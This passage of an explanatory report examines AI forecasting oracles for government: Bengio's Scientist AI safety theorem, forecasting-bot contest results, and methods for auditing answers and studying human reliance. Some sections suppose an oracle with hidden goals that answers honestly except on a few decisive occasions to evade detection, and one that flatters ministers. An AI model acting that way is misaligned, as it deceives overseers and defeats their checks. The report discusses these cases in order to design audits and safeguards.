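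Even training that aims at the posterior will stop short of it, and might produce a predictor that does serious harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that this outcome is very unlikely when no single mistake could cause the harm. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor screens. Making 100 healthy users severely ill might take 100 harmful replies to each, and the predictor would have to pass all 10,000 as safe. If a random predictor had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of making each error, its chance of making them all would be one in 10^20,000.

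Training could still find a dangerous predictor if some signal led towards it. In his talk, Bengio used Go to show how rare purposeful behaviour is. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning line with a probability of 10^−200. Yet trained Go programs win routinely, because training rewards winning. The safety argument therefore depends both on dangerous predictors being rare and on training giving no signal that leads to them. Consequence-invariance is meant to remove the direct signal.

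The theorem needs a precise definition of danger. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the release rule would, over the whole period of use, raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among networks with random starting weights. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make the share in any band. At every step of training,

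probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, if at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes that share at most a thousand times larger, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the definitions guarantee that the dangerous share within each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the share across all bands is too. Showing that the product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

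### Whether the two numbers are small

The figure of one in 10^20,000 assumes that the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues call this illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, a single flaw can cause thousands of similar errors. If a predictor had learned to treat slow, friendly persuasion as harmless, it might approve all 10,000 of the chatbot's replies. If one random network in a million had that flaw in some band, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

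C_bad is even harder to judge. The theorem requires only that it be finite, but the bound is useless unless the product is well below one. Random networks are rarely accurate, so researchers can't generate a sample of accurate ones and count the dangerous ones. Training also changes much more than a network's accuracy, so a random network and a trained one with the same loss may have little else in common.

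A LessWrong discussion, *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, contains an argument about predictors in general that would make C_bad large. One commenter objects that engineers normally fit a predictor to past observations, so there is no need to imagine a scheming agent inside it. The reply is that the model that fits the data best may itself pursue goals, because goal-directed reasoning is more general than rules of thumb. For example, to predict what a clever minister will do, a system may have to plan as she does. Training could then favour planning purely because it improves accuracy.

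Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can model a planner without adopting the planner's goals. A network with hidden goals of its own would either reveal them in its explanations or have to make coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises. But the penalty would be tiny if the network answered honestly on all but a few crucial occasions, so they require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. This helps to the extent that the training questions resemble those that matter in use.

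The full safety case also depends on a neutral prior and dataset, and on the assumption that even the exact posterior would be safe under the release rule. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.4 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects added up, they would raise the probability of that harm from 1% to 36%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

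Readers who don't accept the claim about C_bad may still accept a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its safety approaches the posterior's. This result doesn't depend on what training favours along the way, but it gives no assurance about a predictor whose training stopped early, as all real training does.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself, and it measures them by the posterior instead of by what happens. If nothing in the data suggests that a new drug damages the heart, the posterior will give that damage a low probability, and an answer that recommends the drug can pass as safe. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data. This is a serious limitation for foresight, because people most want forecasts about new situations, where data are scarce.

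Misuse is also outside its scope. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might be enough for a public version: users could ask only for facts, and they could not ask how agents would behave. A health ministry would need an exemption from the second, because it has to know whether parents will obey a school closure and whether nurses will come to work.

The guarantee also applies to a single predictor; Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several predictors that affect one another would be safe. Nor do they cover agents built on top of the predictor. A simple program could turn the predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, querying the predictor for how likely each is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and carrying out the best one. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that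 such an agent was the next step after using the predictor to check other AI systems. He believes that modified training can give the agent the same kind of guarantee.

### Criticism and evidence so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. A brief search in early October 2026 found no results from a trained Scientist AI and no independent assessment of the theorem, though either may exist. LawZero's research page lists two papers about the programme and a study of whether existing language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. The page omits the July paper, so it is only weak evidence that no prototype exists. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they planned to test each component at increasing scales.

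Wiblin says critics worry that the approach might be less sound in practice than on paper, and that it might arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but a version that could compete with the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that nobody knows which approach to safety will work, so it would be foolish to fund only one.

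He also says the design can reuse most of the techniques and data behind today's models. But according to the 2026 paper, the predictor must not start from an existing language model, so LawZero can't get a full version by adapting one. Bengio and colleagues still think retraining an existing model on rewritten data would be a useful experiment, because it could show whether the method makes a model safer and better at reasoning.

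They also propose testing the theorem's assumptions by training many predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but a search that found none would be much less conclusive because it might have missed them.

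## How accurate the answers are and how to check them

Nobody can yet measure how accurate a finished oracle would be. The closest evidence comes from forecasting bots, which use large language models to search the news, reason about a question and return a probability. Since 2024, several organisations have compared these bots with skilled human forecasters.

### Contests with professional forecasters

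When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI would overtake the site's wider community by April 2026 and its selected Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. The benchmark uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training.

In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions and compared the team's pooled forecasts with the Pros' pooled forecasts.

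The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave the true outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −1.25 means about 69%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores so far.

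| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for four seasons and then nearly closed the gap. The spring gap of 1.25 points was too small to distinguish from chance, but the teams may still differ, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If scores kept varying as much from question to question, the teams would need to answer about 830 of the same questions before a gap of that size could be detected.

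The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51 over 63 questions) and led on numerical ones (3.47 over 21 questions). Metaculus warns against giving such small samples much weight, but if the pattern held, a ministry could rely on a bot more to predict the number of patients than to predict whether the beds will run out. The best individual forecasters were still human. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

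On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

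The cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and with hundreds of competitors the top places depend partly on luck. It also rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps a program that can update its forecast at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote it before the cup ended.

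### The price in the prompt

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records, known as superforecasters. A program generates half the benchmark's questions by filling in templates with public data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

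The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

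Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares improving machines with a single round of human forecasts from 2024. The institute lists this among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A less obvious problem with the market questions is that an entrant can score well by copying the market's price. ForecastBench shows its human forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due, and most AI entrants can see it too. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculates the score for simply repeating that price. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. In August, copying the price would have scored 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

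Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 442 were reliably worse than copying the price. None was reliably better once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests, since a few entries would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do reliably beat the price when tested alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The institute also ran its own basic models, which scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Even when given the price, they would have done better to repeat it.

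A ministry asking about its own hospital beds will rarely have a market price to give the bot. The Metaculus matches, in which bots forecast without seeing the Pros' answers, are therefore a better guide to how accurate the bot's answers could be.

### From contest bots to an oracle

These bots search the web and run other programs, and much of their advantage comes from doing so quickly. Preseen's bot, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs to answer one question. A confined oracle, with no access to other computers, would have only the data its keepers gave it, so a good contest score doesn't show how well the same model would forecast from a ministry's files.

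The questions are also easier to settle than most of what a ministry wants to know, because the organisers define in advance what counts as a yes. A bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries doesn't affect them, so the contests provide almost no evidence about questions where people react to the answer.

The tests also don't cover long periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Forecasting how lost schooling will affect children's earnings is therefore far outside the tested range, unlike forecasting bed shortages in six weeks.

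Developers can test a bot without waiting for events to unfold by giving it only the information available on some past date and asking what happened next. They can erase its memory and repeat the test as often as they like. But a search tool may return an article written after the event, or the model's training data may include the outcome. Metaculus's synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superhuman forecasting that rely on such tests, because many of the papers report such leaks.

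### Predicting the effects of actions

There is much less evidence on whether AI can predict what a policy would do. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a second-hand account of conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess whether the systems had passed the average intelligent person. A better test was a few months away.

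Even a perfect score on conditional questions wouldn't be enough, because a minister choosing a policy needs the answer to an interventional one.

The staff suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones, much as the epidemic example averaged over severe and mild outbreaks. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a panel of people but manageable for a program. The method still depends on somebody picking the right factors. At least one company does something like this, but Astral Codex Ten reported no known studies of how well it works.

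Testing causal forecasts is difficult because nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy. The institute's solution is Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure that decision's effect directly. This could reveal whether a system mistakes signs of an outcome for its causes, but not whether it can predict what happens when a real country closes its schools, because programmers wrote the rules that determine the effects in the game.

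Sealed trials, like the school closures in ten towns described earlier, would be a more direct test. Researchers could ask an oracle to forecast the results of many finished but unpublished experiments, then compare its estimates with the measured effects. This would still test the oracle only on policies that people are willing to try on a small scale.

Customers are already using AI forecasts without such results. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government and gives an American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. FutureSearch, a competitor, thinks its forecasts could help decide which medical treatments to fund. The contest scores are weak evidence that they could, because that decision depends on the effects of each treatment.

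### Whether some outcomes are beyond prediction

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, doubts that any system could foresee the events governments most want to know about. Hostile states hide the relevant facts, he writes, and false information is getting cheaper to produce. Training on the past also makes a system more likely to dismiss events without precedent, as CIA analysts did in 1962. After 38 days without spy flights over Cuba, they concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before.

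His other objections would apply even to a system with excellent data. The same present can lead to several futures, and small errors in measuring it can grow until a distant forecast is useless. Governments also change what happens by reacting to one another's moves, while people's reactions to the weather don't affect it. He concludes that social and political prediction will always be less accurate than weather forecasting, and that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification".

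The claim that probabilities for social events are meaningless is too strong, because forecasts of such events can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions that matter most.

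The point about Cuba is stronger. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. That is sound advice for most questions, since most things don't change within three months, but in 1962 it would have pushed a bot towards the analysts' mistake. A season of 99 shared questions probably contains few surprises, so a bot could miss them all and still have a good average score.

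AI itself has been one such surprise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts say that forecasting from past rates fails in this field. Others say that forecasters made one mistake about the general pace of progress, which spoiled many related forecasts. On this view, a hundred missed milestones are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent mistakes would be.

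A forecast can allow for people's reactions to it and still come true, as Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954, so Brenner's argument about feedback is weaker than it looks. But the forecaster has to know how people will react, and forecasting contests about car deliveries don't test that.

Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days, but nobody knows the comparable limit for social events such as elections or epidemics. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters' accuracy at 60 days was therefore limited partly by their own skill, and not only by how predictable the events were. Bots and Pros perform almost equally well, but both could be close to the limit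 of predictability or far below it.

### Scoring what has resolved

The most direct check on an oracle is to record its forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. The scores show whether the oracle is badly calibrated and whether it can tell risky winters from mild ones. The ministry has to choose the questions before it sees the answers and count every one, so that the oracle's supporters can't drop its failures. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95% of the questions and enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

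The scores also need a baseline. A score of 76 out of 100 is less impressive if repeating the market price would score 71. For hospital beds, the ministry could compare the oracle with its existing epidemic model and with the average of past winters.

This check is slow. Suppose the oracle gives 100 separate events a 70% chance each. If it is perfectly calibrated, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen. At one such forecast a week, the ministry would need about two years to check the oracle even this roughly, and only for its 70% forecasts.

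Scoring an oracle's past forecasts against outcomes is least effective for rare disasters. If the oracle puts the chance of a hospital system collapsing at 1% when the true figure is 5%, its expected Brier score worsens by only (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Over 20 such forecasts, there is a 36% chance that no collapse occurs even at the true rate of 5%, and the oracle's record would then show no sign of the error. Scoring also can't reveal an error about a policy that nobody tried.

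### Auditing answers at random

Many of a ministry's questions, such as which regions have spare ventilators or what a law requires, have answers that somebody could check straight away with enough effort. Checking all of them would defeat the purpose of having an oracle, so an auditor checks a random sample. The auditor should draw the sample after the oracle has answered. If the oracle could tell which answers would be checked, it could be careful with those and careless or dishonest with the others.

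Suppose the oracle has given 100,000 answers and the auditor checks 1,000 of them without finding an error. If a share p of all the answers is wrong, the chance of such a clean result is about (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the answers are wrong. That still allows up to about 300 wrong answers out of 100,000. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

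The audit finds common errors, even of kinds nobody thought to look for. But it samples all answers at the same rate, and the wrong ones may be the most important. Suppose only ten of the 100,000 answers are wrong, and those ten were used to decide whether to close schools or evacuate hospitals. Each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the audit would miss all ten about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching even one, the auditor would need to check about 26,000 answers. An oracle with a stake in the outcome might well lie only on such occasions, because frequent lies would get it caught.

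The ministry can make better use of its checks by deciding which answers matter most and checking a larger share of them. Suppose it marks 1,000 answers as decisive, and the auditor checks a random 500 of them and 500 of the other 99,000. If none of the 1,000 checks finds an error, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most four of the decisive answers are wrong. If five were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 32. The limit for the ordinary answers rises to about 590, which is acceptable if they concern matters like bus timetables. For the gravest decisions, the auditor should check every answer.

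These figures hold only if auditors recognise every wrong answer they check. If auditors overlook one error in five, the original limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. If the oracle's answers rest on a false assumption about how the virus spreads and the auditors share it, the auditors will miss every error that follows from it, however large the sample. Even if an audit finds no errors in last year's answers about influenza, it sets no limit on the error rate for answers about a new virus.

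Forecasts are harder to audit. The auditor can check whether the oracle used the right bed counts and interpreted the question properly, but can judge the probability itself only from the oracle's forecasting scores.

### Asking the same thing in different ways

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known. If the oracle gives a 30% chance of a bed shortage by 6 April and a 25% chance of one by 20 April, at least one figure is wrong, because any shortage by the earlier date is also a shortage by the later one. Such tests need only a few extra questions, and the ministry can apply them to forecasts for 2040 that it would otherwise have to accept without checking.

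They also show that an inconsistent forecaster could be more accurate whatever happens. Suppose the oracle puts the probability of a bed shortage at 60% in one session and the probability of no shortage at 55% in another. These add up to 115% instead of 100%. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5% and 47.5%, which lowers the total Brier score by about 0.011 whether or not the beds run out. The ministry can be sure of this improvement without knowing anything about the epidemic.

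Telling the Future reports that forecasting bots now take into account that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes misapply probability in other ways. A consistency test would catch many of these errors, but it would miss an oracle whose wrong answers were consistent with each other. For example, an oracle that wrongly treated the virus as harmless could give coherent forecasts that were all far too low.

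The same method can test for flattery. The ministry could put one question to separate copies of the oracle, first on behalf of a minister who has promised to keep the schools open and then on behalf of one who wants to close them. If the estimated effect of closure changes with the minister's wishes, at least one answer is based on something other than the evidence. The question has to be about what closure would do, regardless of who orders it. If the ministry asked only whether deaths will rise, the oracle might properly give different answers, because the minister's wishes are evidence about what the ministry will do.

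Contest scores don't measure this kind of honesty. The Metaculus prompt contains the question, some background, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news, with no hint of which answer anyone would prefer. A bot could score well there and still tell ministers what they want to hear. The paired test would also miss an oracle whose answers were too optimistic by the same amount for everyone.

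### Comparing systems built separately

*July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with the reasons each system gave. For some questions, readers can compare these with forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Disagreement is a warning that takes little effort to spot. If two systems give 20% and one gives 60%, somebody should find out why before acting on any of the forecasts. The reason may be harmless, because the three companies' forecasts date from different days between mid-June and late July, and one system may have had later news.

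Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose each of three systems gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. Suppose instead that each system is still wrong 10% of the time, but false press reports mislead all three on 5% of questions. They will then all be wrong on about one question in 20, or about 50 times as often.

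Shared errors of this sort are likely because many forecasting bots use the same few language models and the same news, and on ForecastBench most of them receive the same market price. Some developers look for variety. One bot in the spring contest included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated less with those of the other models.

The contests also show that combining more systems doesn't always improve forecasts. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, the top ten together scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08 because the weak bots lowered the combined score. A ministry would do better with three good systems that use different models and data than with 30 versions of the same system. Brenner expects rival AI systems to disagree most of the time, and warns that consensus within a government would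 make a surprise more likely.

### Asking for reasons

People can check an oracle's reasons even when the outcome is years away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. After about five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in 2025 had found no significant reduction in infections. The United States also has no routine count of colds across the population, so the result might be impossible to verify.

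A reader can look up that trial and, if it doesn't exist or had the opposite result, catch an invented or distorted source without waiting until 2040. The last reason is useful because it reveals a defect in the question. For example, the ministry would want to know before an epidemic that half its hospitals don't report staffed beds at weekends.

Checking the sources doesn't show whether the probability is right, however, because every statement in the list could be true whether the right figure is 2% or 20%. The listed reasons may also have had little to do with how the system reached its figure, or the system may have left out the strongest evidence on the other side. The auditor can look for omissions by asking a separately built system for the best case against the forecast, but this won't reveal a consideration that both systems have missed.

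The ministry can get early warning that a forecast is wrong by asking the oracle for intermediate predictions, or by testing any of its reasons that can be checked soon. For example, if the oracle expects a bed shortage because infections are doubling every six days, the ministry can check that by counting infections next week.

### A system that never errs but may decline

Because every check lets some errors through, the ministry might ask for an oracle that answers only when it is certain. It would then also have to measure how many useful questions the oracle answered, since a system could achieve perfect accuracy by answering "don't know" to everything. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that such a system has a further drawback.

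According to one theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. Here, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving any problem whose answer a person can prove.

The proof uses the question of whether a given computer program always finishes, whatever its input. The system is called A here. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which works as follows.

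1. G takes as input another program P and a record of A's reasoning about P. It checks that every step in the record is one A could really have taken.
2. If the record ends with A declaring that P always finishes, G runs P on that same input and then returns something different from whatever P returned.
3. Otherwise G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that A has correctly declared to finish. But A can never declare that G always finishes. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that declaration. G would then have to return something different from what it returns on that input, which is impossible. So A has to decline, even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always finishes.

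A person's advantage here comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate, an assumption A can't safely use in the same way. No audit could establish that A is accurate, since even 1,000 checks that find no errors are consistent with an error rate of 0.3%. Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because the new system would have its own version of G.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. For a network of any size, there is a case with a very short proof that no route exists, but an accurate and trusted system can't give that answer without running for almost as many steps as the network's size. They also relax accuracy to a loose form of calibration, in which the system's probabilities may be off by up to 25 percentage points. Even then, for any such system that always finishes running, there is a program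 that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, but the system must always decline to answer questions about it.

The theorem doesn't show how often a careful oracle would have to decline. Panigrahy and Sharan built these cases to defeat the system in question, and they accept that it could still solve a vast number of others. The proof doesn't rule out an oracle that answers every question a ministry has about ventilators.

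The cases all refer back to the system itself. A forecast that its readers act on has a similar structure, so the problem can arise in practice. If the ministry hires every nurse when the forecast chance of a bed shortage reaches 50%, and none otherwise, any forecast it receives will lead it to act in a way that makes the forecast false. An oracle that never gives a false forecast therefore has to decline to answer, and the ministry hires nobody. A hospital director who trusts the oracle and knows the ministry's habits can work this out and put the chance of a shortage at 70%. The oracle may have reached the same figure, but giving it to the ministry would make it false, because the ministry would then hire every nurse.

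## How people take and use the answers

An accurate forecast helps only if it changes the reader's beliefs enough to change what they do. Suppose a minister could spend £4 million on extra nurses to prevent a bed shortage that would otherwise do £10 million of harm. She should hire them if the chance of a shortage is above 40%. If her own estimate is 30% and the oracle's correct forecast is 70%, she has to move more than a quarter of the way towards the forecast before she would hire them. Most experiments on AI advice measure how accurate people's judgments become, but a judgment can become more accurate without changing the decision.

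### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's value in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, a model now several generations old, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group, average errors were 24% smaller in the first group and 28% smaller in the second.

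A question about the Bitcoin network's computing power explains part of this odd result. With that question excluded, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the biased one still cut them by 29%. People can't simply have been copying the biased assistant. When the researchers asked the assistants directly how many commercial flights would operate on a certain day, the biased one answered 46% too high and the good one 4% too high, yet people using the biased one made smaller errors on that question.

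Some of the benefit may have come from seeing any number of roughly the right size, because some participants made wild guesses and the control group's chatbot offered no numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial doesn't isolate the reason for the gain. The trial also doesn't compare AI help with no AI, since every participant had a chatbot.

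A more recent pilot suggests that the gain varies widely around the average from person to person. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had 77 students and other adults in Berkeley forecast events that people were betting on at the prediction market Polymarket. Only some could consult a language model, and Ming afterwards grouped them by how they had used it. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

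| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged a score of about 0.136, barely better than the people without it. Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming says the best group matched or beat the market, but its score was slightly worse than the market's.

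These differences may not come from the way people used the AI. Ming didn't assign anyone a style, and the people who reasoned with the AI were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong. The two most striking groups had nine people each. Participants also worked in teams of three, so their forecasts weren't independent. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger trial.

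Adding people to a good model doesn't reliably improve its predictions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), people and language models ranked live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The correlation with the actual rankings was 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators and 0.74 for the best model. No team of people and models beat that model, though nobody could have been sure beforehand which model would be best. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), traders bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when repeated. Depending on the field, the best market had either only human traders or a mix of people and AI.

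Good advice can also fail because people can't carry it out. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that a chess program's evaluation often has little practical value, because it assumes a precise sequence of moves that most players couldn't find. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The models helped less than most of the surveyed forecasters had expected. A ministry that asks how to open 500 beds in five weeks should therefore say in the question that its staff have never opened more than 50.

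### Ignoring good advice and following bad

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. To measure both, researchers usually record a person's own answer, show them the AI's, and then record their final answer. This lets researchers count how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI's was correct.

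How often people miss the benefit of an AI's answers, or are misled by them, depends heavily on which cases researchers count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and that it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second rate includes many cases in which the AI agreed with the team and so could not have misled it. When one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

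Under-reliance looks much more common in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which counts only disagreements. It analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether people would be arrested again. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) also found that even novices at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, didn't follow AI advice blindly.

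Forecasts need a different measure, because a single probability is rarely right or wrong. One can ask instead how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A minister who puts the chance of an event at 30%, hears 70% from the oracle and settles on 40% has moved a quarter of the way toward its answer, giving it a weight of 0.25. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs, before and after an AI recommendation, from 377 people. Researchers can use data like these to work out which weight would have made the final estimates most accurate. If the minister's estimates typically miss the true chance by 20 points and the oracle's by 10, and their errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, and she should have settled on 62%. A weight below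 the best one is under-reliance, and a weight above it is over-reliance.

### Reasons and second opinions

Showing people the AI's reasons often fails to stop them from accepting wrong answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites several studies in which explanations led people to accept wrong predictions without checking them. It also discusses a theory that people check an explanation only when the risk of being wrong outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes an official half an hour and an undetected error wastes 20 hours. If the oracle is wrong once in 20 answers, a check saves an hour on average and is worth doing. If the oracle improves to one error in 100, a check saves only 12 minutes, so a sensible official stops checking. People therefore become less likely to catch the remaining errors as the oracle improves.

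Berger and colleagues propose getting the person's answer and the AI's separately. If the two agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen no advice breaks the tie. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, because of how each method settles disagreements. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. Applying the average rates gives the following numbers of right answers.

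| Who settles the disagreement | When the AI is right (21 cases) | When the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody, because the AI always wins | 21 | 0 | 21 |

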